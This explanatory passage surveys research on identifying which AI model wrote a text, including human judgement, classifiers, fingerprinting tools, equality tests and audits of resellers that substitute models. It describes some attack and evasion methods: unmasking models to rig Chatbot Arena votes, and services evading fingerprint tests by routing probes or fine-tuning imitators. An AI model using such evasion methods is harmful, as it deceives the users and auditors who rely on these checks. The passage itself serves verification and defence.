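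The 14 participants who had worked in computer vision did no better than the other six. Some participants found real cues, such as the white backgrounds common in DataComp. Others relied on cues such as the presence of people, which doesn't help because all three datasets contain pictures of people. The participants had enough labelled examples, unlike the Czech readers, so they may have struggled because the differences between the datasets are spread over many weak cues. A network trained on a million images from each dataset can combine these cues, but a person browsing a few hundred images probably can't.

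In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) tested whether two machine-learning researchers could tell apart passages from C4 and FineWeb, two collections of web pages. The researchers looked through labelled passages, then sorted 50 unlabelled ones from each collection. They averaged 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 88% for a small language model trained for the task. Both collections come from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and differ mainly in how their makers filtered and cleaned it.

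People did only slightly better than chance in both studies. Their task was also easier than that of a user who suspects that a model was trained on another model's outputs. The participants saw the training data, whereas the user sees only what the model writes after training has mixed that data with everything else. A teacher model with very distinctive outputs might still be easier to recognise than a collection of web pages, but neither experiment tested this.

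### What a name does to judgement

Most users know, or think they know, which model they are using before they read its answer. Several experiments have given different people the same texts with true labels, false labels or none, to measure how much this kind of knowledge changes their opinion of a text.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 judgements from crowd workers on pairs of texts, one human and one from AI. The texts were rephrased Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. Without labels, the workers misidentified the human text 50% of the time for the introductions and persuasive paragraphs, which is no better than chance, and 43% of the time for the summaries. With labels, they tended to favour whichever text was marked as human. For the introductions, 49% preferred the human text when it had no label,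 65% when it was labelled correctly and 32% when the researchers swapped the labels.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) found a smaller shift in the same direction. The study used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them, and 556 people chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's version fitted each style better. The texts were the same in all three conditions, but people picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name.

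These labels said "human" or "AI", whereas an agent's user sees the name of a particular model. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and in one comparison Claude's score fell from 60% under its own name to about 18% under Gemini's. But the judges were AI models, and Haverals and Martin found that AI judges react to labels about two and a half times as strongly as people do. Model names very likely affect human users too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

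Labels don't always change what people experience. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better with an ordinary computer mouse when told it was AI-assisted, but their performance and their ratings afterwards were no different. People using a mouse can see immediately how well they are doing, which isn't true of people judging literary style. An agent's work is somewhere between the two. A failed test is hard to explain away, but whether a plan seems "thoughtful" could easily be influenced by the model name in the menu.

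In August 2025, when many ChatGPT users were complaining that the new GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, an anonymous developer built a website that let people compare the two without knowing which was which. VentureBeat's *this website lets you blind test gpt 5 vs gpt 4o* describes how visitors saw two answers to the same prompt, picked the one they liked better and learned after 5, 10 or 20 rounds which model they had favoured. A slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. In a study by Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations of AI, evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o.

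Neither of these tests measured recognition, since nobody had to name the model. The developer had also removed an important clue by instructing both models to write short answers without formatting. Otherwise, the developer explained, it was "too easy to see which one is which". That is one person's impression, but it suggests that regular users could have recognised the two models by their layout in the normal product, where the site's restrictions did not apply.

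A nearly even split also doesn't show whether individual users could tell the models apart. If half of them always chose GPT-4o and half always chose GPT-5, the total would be 50–50 even though everyone had distinguished the two perfectly. Individual records would be much more informative. Someone who said beforehand that they preferred GPT-4o would have only about a 1 in 50 chance of picking it in at least 15 of 20 rounds by guessing. But visitors chose whether to post their results, and a GPT-4o fan who had voted for GPT-5 had an obvious reason not to.

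## Programs that name the model from its text

If a program can identify a model from its text alone, the text must contain clues to its source, whether or not people can use them. Researchers can also remove one kind of clue at a time and measure how much the program's accuracy falls, which is much harder with human readers.

### How a classifier learns to tell models apart

Sun and colleagues built a classifier that named the correct model for 97.1% of texts, choosing among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected the texts between November 2024 and February 2025, so the results apply to models that are now about two years old.

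The researchers first sent the same prompts to every model, so that the topic of a reply could not reveal its source. They kept 11,000 replies from each model, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They then took an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, and added a layer that converts those numbers into a score for each of the five candidate models. During training, the program processed up to 512 tokens of each labelled reply, predicted which model had written it and adjusted its weights to make the right answer more likely. After three passes through the training replies, the researchers measured how often it identified the right model for the 5,000 held-out test replies.

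With only two candidate models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%. The five-way classifier reached 90.8% even with ELMo, an embedding model from 2018, so the task doesn't require an advanced program.

A classifier could score well by learning quirks of one set of prompts, so Sun and colleagues also tested classifiers on replies to prompts from other collections. The replies came from four smaller models, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. A classifier trained on replies to UltraChat, a set of mostly artificial conversations, correctly named the model behind 92.4% of replies to WildChat, which contains prompts from real users.

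However, the classifier can only name models it was trained on. When the researchers left Grok out of the training, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT.

### Where the signal lies

To find out what distinguishes the models, Sun and colleagues altered the replies in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

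| Version of the replies | Accuracy among the five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation and formatting | 95.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Much of the signal is in the choice of words. Shuffling them lowers accuracy by only about eight percentage points, even though it destroys every sentence. Some differences are easy to see. GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on". A reader would hardly notice others, such as Claude's lower use of "the", "and" and "of". A simple program that weighted each word and pair of words was right 85.5% of the time.

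The models' replies also differed in content. GPT-4o mini paraphrased and translated the replies, replacing many of the original words, yet the classifiers' accuracy stayed above 90%. But these classifiers had been trained on rewritten replies. A program trained only on ordinary replies might do much worse on rewritten ones, and so might a person.

Image captions give clearer evidence that content matters. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four models to describe the same 10,000 images and trained a classifier that identified the model for 99.5% of captions. Claude often mentioned the lighting, for example, and Gemini the camera angle. When the researchers reduced three of the models' captions to keywords, a classifier was still right 92.9% of the time. They then had an image generator make pictures from the full captions and tried to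 identify the model from the pictures. Accuracy fell to about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Someone who sees only what other software makes from a model's text may therefore have little evidence of which model wrote it.

Sun and colleagues identified the model with around 50% accuracy from the first token of a reply alone, and gained little from reading past 256 tokens. Style instructions did little to hide the models. With the four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the researchers asked for at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. Here too, the classifiers had trained on replies written under the same instructions.

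Changes to the sampling settings, which control how a model picks each token, were much harder to detect. Sun and colleagues generated text from one Llama model with different sampling methods, and their classifiers could tell two methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, was somewhat easier to detect. With five temperatures to choose from, a classifier was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A single reply is therefore very little evidence that a provider has changed the temperature.

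Models of different sizes from one family were also hard to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The hardest pair to distinguish was the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions, where it was right 63.1% of the time. This matters because a provider that wants to save money might well substitute a smaller model from the same family. If the classifier's errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 replies would raise its accuracy on the hardest pair from 63% to about 91%.

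### Unmasking models in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads two anonymous replies, votes for the better one and then learns which models wrote them. Someone who could recognise a model before voting could push it up or down the ranking, so researchers have tested how easy models are to recognise.

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), models asked "Who are you?" named themselves or their maker more than 90% of the time. The wording made a big difference. "How should I refer to you as an AI?" worked every time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models usually gave only a family name, such as Llama. Chatbot Arena already discarded votes on replies that contained such a name.

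*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) asked the same kind of question of unreleased models that companies were testing in the Arena under code names. It linked 64 of them to ten companies and left another 14 unidentified, including "kiwi" and "pineapple". These identifications depend on the models' own answers about their identity.

The second method in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* identifies a model from the text of its replies, so the model doesn't have to name itself. The attacker picks a prompt in advance and collects 50 replies to it from the target model and 50 from a mixture of other models. A simple statistical program is then trained on word counts to tell the two groups apart. With ordinary English prompts, it was right 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the target. Accuracy was higher with questions about mathematics or in languages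 such as Spanish, and with the best prompts it exceeded 95% for most models. Even a program given only the number of words in the reply was right 67% to 78% of the time.

These scores come from a yes-or-no task in which half the replies came from the target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The target would be much rarer on the real site. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, note that the Arena had more than 190 models, so each would appear in only about 1% of comparisons. If all 190 were equally common, and the program caught 95% of the target's replies but also flagged 5% of the others, only about 9% of the replies it flagged would have come from the target. The attacker still has an advantage over ordinary users, because the program only needs to recognise replies to one prepared prompt.

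### Testing for one particular model

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) presents a test for whether one particular model wrote a text. The test requires no labelled examples and uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token.

For a text of *N* tokens, the test calculates the average surprise, or *log-perplexity*:

−(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(token | all earlier tokens)

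Here *p* is the probability that the suspected model gives to the token that actually appears. If that model wrote the text, the average surprise should be close to the model's *entropy*, which is the average surprise expected for its own writing. If something else wrote the text, the average usually differs from the entropy. The test therefore attributes the text to the model only if the gap between the two values is small enough.

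The person running the test chooses how large a gap to accept, trading off false attributions against misses. Radvand and colleagues prove that both error rates fall exponentially as the text gets longer. Doubling the length roughly squares the error rate, so 10% would become 1%.

The proof covers only sources that the test can distinguish from the suspected model. If another source's text is, on average, as probable under that model as the model's own text, a longer text won't help. The test also needs the model's probabilities. Anyone can calculate these for a model with public weights, but Anthropic, for instance, doesn't provide them for Claude. A tester can estimate them by sampling the model repeatedly, and about 1,000 samples gave nearly the same results as exact probabilities in most of the settings Radvand and colleagues tried. Agents are harder to test because the probabilities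 depend on everything the model has received, including a system prompt that the user may never see.

### Naming the source without a list

Desai and colleagues tested whether today's leading models can identify the source of a text without special training. They collected 2,542 English texts from 34 models made by 11 companies. Each model wrote up to 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces from the same set of prompts. Five models then acted as judges. Each judge received one text at a time, with no list of candidates, sample texts or web access. It had to name the company, model family and exact version, quote the passages that pointed to them, and explain which evidence was decisive.

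The table gives the percentage of texts each judge got right. It starts with the company scores, first for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (the big three), then for texts from the other eight companies, and then for all texts.

| Judge | Company, big three | Company, other eight | Company, all texts | Family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 59.9 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
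| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 49.7 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 44.8 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

Claude Fable 5.2 misattributed only two of the 973 texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It named the right company for every text by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in September and October, after its June 2026 knowledge cutoff. It therefore can't simply have memorised each model's style, and a company's style evidently carries over from one release to the next. Fable did as well on texts from Google and OpenAI as on those from Anthropic, so it wasn't just recognising its own writing either.

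Fable named the exact version correctly for 64% of texts from the three oldest models, which came out before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead. This is probably because Fable had seen much more text from models that had been public for longer.

Hit rates also overstate the judges' accuracy. Fable caught nearly every Claude text, but it was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% of the time when it answered "OpenAI". It gave these two names to many texts from smaller companies, possibly because some of those companies had trained their models on Claude's or GPT's outputs. The false alarm rate works out to about 13% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. These errors almost vanish if the user knows the model comes from one of the big three, but an answer of "Claude" or "GPT"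 is much less trustworthy if the agent might run on a cheaper model such as Kimi or Qwen.

Language made little difference. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98.2% of the big three's opinion pieces in seven other languages, including Hindi and Japanese. Length may matter more, and many of an agent's messages are only a sentence or two long, but the study contains little evidence about very short texts. Only 29 of the 973 texts from the big three had fewer than 500 words, and Fable was right about all of them.

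### The style of each company

Because the judges had to explain every answer, Desai and colleagues could compile a profile of each company's style. They split the explanations into observations, grouped those that described the same habit, and kept the habits that a judge noted much more often for one company than for the others. The three best judges largely agreed on the styles of the big three companies.

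| Models | Style | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Hedges claims, points out gaps in the evidence and likes aphorisms | Curly quotation marks; no comma before the last item in a list |
| Claude | Treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends quietly | Spaces around dashes |
| Gemini | Piles up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés, and invents sources and quotations in news articles | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

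People can easily check some of the punctuation habits, but a program that displays or copies the text may remove them, for example by converting all the quotation marks to one kind.

These profiles differ from Sun and colleagues' profiles of 2024 models, in which ChatGPT's replies were descriptive and detailed, while Claude's were brief and plain. In the newer study, GPT's news articles are often general where other models' are specific, and Claude's opinion pieces are full of accurate detail. Part of the difference may come from comparing chat replies with articles, but the 2024 rule that a detailed answer means ChatGPT may no longer be reliable.

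A convincing explanation doesn't show that the judge is right. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also quoted passages and gave reasons, but they named OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text. They attributed supposed GPT traits to other companies' texts more often than to GPT's own. The more accurate judges may not be describing their real reasons either, just as Polanyi's subjects named the wrong syllables.

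However, there is independent evidence that the companies' styles really differ. Desai and colleagues compared the models by how often they used the 150 most common words and by 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. In stories, news and opinion pieces alike, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was most similar to another model from the same company.

### Are models starting to write alike?

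Several 2026 studies suggest that AI writing is already very uniform or becoming more so. According to Desai and colleagues, both Jiang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found that different models write very similarly, and *StoryScope* found the same of the models' fiction. Clark, Martin and Mahowald found that recent models from several companies share a dense style, which saves tokens but is harder for people to read. Long strings of nouns are one sign of it.

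Two models can write very similar texts and still differ in a few consistent ways. Sun and colleagues measured the word overlap between two replies to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.66 for replies from the same model and 0.50 for replies from different models. A classifier could almost always tell the models apart even though their replies shared many words.

Desai and colleagues tested whether the dense style could explain why their judges confused newer models with Claude or GPT. They measured six signs of density, such as stacked nouns and unusual word pairs, and removed their statistical effect from the comparison. The six measures accounted for only 6% to 8% of the variation in the average style feature. After this adjustment, the newest Kimi and GLM models were still closest to a Claude model, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still closest to a GPT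 model. Density accounted for part of the newer models' shift towards Claude, which typically shrank to 60% of its original size, and to 48% for Kimi K3. It doesn't explain why the Qwen and MiniMax models moved towards GPT, because that shift stayed about as large as before.

The growing similarity between models is probably a bigger problem for people than for programs. A reader who notices only the general tone will find it less and less useful, while a program can still combine hundreds of small differences in word frequency. The similarity also makes smaller companies' models harder to identify. Fable recognised 93% of texts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, but none from Kimi K3, released in July.

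### What a human reader could learn

An attentive reader can easily see several of the clues that programs use, such as opening words and formatting, and may need only a few examples to start learning them. With only ten training samples, a classifier built by Sun and colleagues picked the right model out of four 40.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the highest scores depend on combining many weak clues, which people did badly in the experiments with training datasets. This may be why the researchers were much less accurate by eye than their program was.

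Claude Fable 5.2 learned to recognise companies' styles without being trained to, apparently just through exposure to text. That is somewhat encouraging for users, although Fable has seen far more text than any person could read. Users have one advantage, which is that they can start working with a new model on the day it comes out, while a judge like Fable is limited to what was in its training data. Someone who has used two recent versions side by side for a month might tell them apart better than Fable can, though nobody seems to have tested this.

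Chatbot Arena would be a good place to practise guessing which model wrote a response, because it reveals the models' names after every vote. A record of those guesses would be much better evidence of skill than a list of stylistic traits, because even people who guess very badly could write such a list.

Until someone has such a record, their claim that a text sounds like Claude is more believable than their claim that it came from Opus 5.5 rather than Opus 5. The best judges rarely confused Claude with GPT or Gemini but almost never identified a current version. Users who suspect that a company has quietly replaced one of its models with another face the harder task of telling versions apart, and a familiar style is poor evidence that the model is the same.

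## Tests and records that show which model answered

A classifier is limited to the text a model happens to write, but someone who can use the service can choose the questions, repeat them, and send the same ones to a service they trust. Security specialists have long identified computers this way. For example, the network scanner Nmap sends a machine unusual messages and infers its operating system from the replies.

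### Questions chosen to tell models apart

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a program that sends an application eight questions to identify the model behind it. A useful question draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt and sampling settings. Harmful requests work well because models refuse in different words, and the system prompt barely changes the refusal. Questions about a model's own training also help because models often invent the answers, and different models tend to invent different ones. The researchers chose the eight questions that worked best together from about 50 candidates.

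The program converts each question and answer into numbers, and a small neural network combines the eight pairs and picks one of 42 models. For training, the researchers ran every model with 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and extras such as retrieved documents. They then tested the program on combinations not used in training. It named the right model 95.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for guessing, and about 90% of the time after three questions. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with closely related models, such as a version fine-tuned by another company. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) reports 93.9% accuracy with three questions chosen by an automated search.

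A second version of LLMmap stores a signature for each model, so users can add new models without retraining the network. It was right 91% of the time for models from its training and 81% for models the researchers added later. A further step, which decides whether a model has a stored signature at all, was right about 82% of the time. LLMmap is much worse at naming the parent of a fine-tuned model. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the true parent first in only 5 of 22 cases.

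An application can also make its model harder to identify. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced every reply that contained a model maker's name or a standard refusal, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, but it recovered when they switched to other kinds of question.

### Comparing two sets of replies

A buyer who pays for a particular model only needs to know whether the service answers as that model would. A model's wording varies from one reply to the next, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that the service is running a different model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many replies from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model.

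Their measure, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), depends on how similar pairs of replies to the same prompt are:

MMD = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two replies from the trusted copy, *y* and *y*′ are two replies from the service, and *k* is a similarity score based on how many positions have the same token in both replies. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, a trusted reply and a service reply should match as well as two replies from the same source, and the MMD will be close to zero. If two trusted replies match in 12 places on average, two service replies in 14, and a trusted reply and a service reply in 9, the MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8.

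Chance alone will produce some difference between the two sets of replies. To find out how much, the tester can shuffle all the replies into two random groups, recalculate the MMD and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the original, the tester concludes that the two sources differ. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median *power*, or detection rate, of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected every complete swap between model families, but only about 75% of swaps between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

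In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (services that each offer one model) from nine companies. All were supposed to serve Llama models, but eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test can't identify the cause of such a difference. Perplexity's replies were less varied than those from Meta's weights, which might mean a different model or only a different temperature setting.

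Slight quantization may be harder to catch than those simulations suggest. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the same test caught quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but no better than chance when 20% of the replies came from the quantized model and the rest were genuine. A text classifier like the one Sun and colleagues built was also no better than guessing, telling a model from its quantized copy about 50% of the time.

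### When an honest service looks different

A false alarm is more serious than a miss for anyone who plans to accuse a company publicly. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested honest services whose system prompt, temperature or retrieved documents differed from the reference's. Model equality testing raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials, and LLMmap in 19 of 30. When the settings matched, the figures were 1 in 16 and 5 in 16.

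Model equality testing correctly detected a difference in the replies, but the buyer wanted to know whether the model was different. Users rarely know an agent's system prompt, so this test is a poor way to check the model in someone else's agent.

Fang and colleagues' own method uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models answer questions about famous facts correctly, and a model asked about very obscure facts gives a different answer each time. The method uses questions between these extremes, where one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes the same wrong answer, while others often give different ones. The tester collects between about 100 and 700 such questions, measures how often the genuine model's answers vary, and checks whether the suspect service's answers differ from the genuine model's more often than that. This caught all 155 substitutions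 in the main test, with no false alarms on 16 honest services. It also made no mistakes in the trials with altered settings. However, Fang and colleagues ran this comparison on their own method. Having no false alarms in 30 trials is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

Another cheap test asks a model to choose a letter, number or colour. Models choose some answers more often than others, so 50 answers to the same question give a recognisable pattern. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five such questions 50 times each and use a chi-squared test, a standard way of comparing counts, to check whether the pattern matches the genuine model's. They tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four claimed models they studied in detail, more than 99.5% of verdicts were right, and an audit cost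 between 0.3 and 5 cents. Building the reference pattern takes another 5,000 requests, but it can be reused. A changed setting could still trigger an alarm when the model was the same.

A provider can also save money by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual replies that don't fit. Like Radvand and colleagues' test, it compares how surprising a reply is to the claimed model with how surprising that model's own writing usually is:

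*z* = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An unusual temperature shifts the scores of all the replies together. The program therefore finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if this count exceeds the genuine model's highest count across 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that served the claimed model. When a closely related model wrote 10% of the replies, it detected the substitution 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and settings. Model equality testing detected none of these substitutions under comparable conditions. But *API-TAIL* never detected one substitute, an older Qwen model served from its developer's own platform with default settings. The method needs the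 claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT.

A dishonest service could pass any of these tests by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. It could also train a cheap model to pass. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026), weaker models fine-tuned to imitate stronger ones consistently evaded several fingerprinting methods. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence that the model is different than a passed test is that the service is honest.

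### Token counts and log-probabilities

Most APIs charge by the token and report how many tokens each request used. Model families use different token vocabularies, so the same paragraph might come to 100 tokens for one model and 115 for another. A tester can send passages in several languages and compare the reported counts with each candidate model's counts for the same passages. A hidden system prompt adds the same number of tokens to every count, so the tester can remove its effect by comparing the differences between passages.

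Matching token counts suggest that two models share a vocabulary, but not necessarily the same weights. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's vocabulary, and models of different sizes in one family often share one. The service also controls the count it reports. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *What the Middleman Delivers* that five of 20 resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The extra tokens could have been hidden instructions or inflated billing.

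*Log-probabilities* reveal much more about the weights. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these numbers. They do this ten times, average the results for each possible token, and compare them with ten earlier readings:

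*S* = average, over all the tokens seen, of |earlier average − later average|

Other traffic on the server and differences between machines make the numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed. The researchers therefore shuffle the readings, as in model equality testing, to see whether *S* is larger than chance would explain.

Fine-tuning and quantization typically affect all of a model's weights, so even a one-letter prompt can reveal the change. Chauvin and colleagues' method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. Model equality testing became reliable only when the researchers removed half the weights. A year of hourly checks on a service would cost about 14 cents with their method at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. They monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found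 signs of repeated changes, including nine across 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks.

Comparing log-probabilities over time is probably the best available way to find out whether a service has changed since last week. But a tester can't tell from them whether the change was a new model, new hardware or an edited system prompt. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities at all. Using them to verify a named model is harder, because the tester needs a trusted copy to compare with, and Cai and colleagues found that even the same weights gave slightly different values on different software and chips.

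### Asking the model its name

Models in Chatbot Arena usually gave the right name or maker when asked who they were. The question is less reliable than this suggests, because a harness can give the model another name. Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models in a system prompt that they were Llama, made by Meta. The models generally claimed to be Llama, though a few replies contradicted the prompt.

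Models also give wrong names without any such instruction. Pasquini and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, while a larger Phi-3 model correctly called itself Phi. They think the usual cause is training on text from other companies' models. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misnamed their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

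When a model says it is ChatGPT, that is weaker evidence than when it gives an obscure name, which few other models would have learned to claim. A wrong name doesn't prove distillation, since a model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from the many ChatGPT replies on ordinary web pages. Asking a model what it is is also little use for detecting a swap within a family. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their size or precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were right.

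The question "Who created you?" still works well as one of several in LLMmap. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is easy to recognise, as long as the tester compares that answer with known answers instead of believing it.

### Audits of resellers

Much of the evidence of substitution concerns resellers, which pass requests on to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and often charge less or serve countries that those companies don't. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models from each of three resellers with LLMmap, and 11 of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights.

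Four of the 11 don't look like cost-cutting, because LLMmap matched them to a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The reseller may have used whatever model it had access to, or LLMmap may have been wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on services they had set up themselves, its false alarm rate was 3%. At that rate, 24 endpoints that served the advertised model would produce about one false alarm. At the rate of 5 in 16 from Fang and colleagues' test, they would produce seven or eight.

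One of the largest differences was on a medical exam, where the three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37% of questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. LLMmap still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers may have changed the settings or used a different model similar enough for LLMmap to mistake it for Gemini. In either case, a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the large drop in accuracy.

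Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints from six resellers with their knowledge questions and flagged seven, six of which were supposed to be Claude. Two of the flagged endpoints were close to the threshold. Seven resellers sold the same Claude models at two prices. The cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 failed at five of these resellers, and the more expensive version failed at one.

The newest audit, by Wu and colleagues, covers 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that undercut the official price gave answers that differed from the official service's for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but not firmly established. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, the result changed for seven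 of them, so a single audit can go out of date within weeks. Four resellers also returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them, a problem unrelated to the model's identity that could matter a great deal to someone running an agent.

These figures don't show how common substitution is overall, because none of the researchers picked resellers at random. They also show very little about the companies that make the models, because each audit treats the official service as genuine. If OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra itself, the reference would change too. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider's ordinary operations can change what a model's name refers to while the provider still considers it the same model.

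### Records made at the source

The company that runs a model can create evidence of the model's identity while it is running. Users then don't have to infer the identity from the model's behaviour, but they do have to decide whom to trust.

With a *digital signature*, the company uses a secret key to sign each reply together with the request and the model's name. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and it becomes invalid if a reseller alters any of these items. Wu and colleagues note that the protection depends on which items the company signs. Users also have to trust the company not to sign a false model name.

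*Hardware attestation* transfers much of that trust to the chip maker. The model runs in a sealed part of the processor that the server's owner cannot secretly alter. The chip signs a short code calculated from the software and weights inside, and the user compares it with a published code. Cai and colleagues found that running a small Llama model this way on an Nvidia H100 chip reduced output by about 15% with a single request and 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how providers work.

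Users of attestation must trust the chip maker and whoever publishes the identifying code for the genuine model. Anyone can calculate that code if the model's weights are public, but only the maker can if they are secret, as Claude's are. For a secret model, attestation could show that the same weights ran today as last week, but users would have to take the maker's word for the model's name. Attestation can't show what data the model learned from, and it doesn't protect a reply that has left the sealed environment unless the company also signs the reply.

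*Cryptographic proofs* remove the need to trust the chip maker. The company publishes a code that commits it to a particular set of weights without revealing them. With each reply, it supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced the reply. Users still have to trust whoever says the weights belong to the advertised model, and the proof doesn't cover training data either.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights, far fewer than a modern language model has. Newer systems may be much faster, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial.

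A check that takes less computation is possible for models with public weights. A model's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed. If the provider shares the seed, a checker can run the same request on their own copy of the model and see whether nearly the same tokens come out. The checker has to trust only that copy. *DiFR* (2025) develops a test of this kind.

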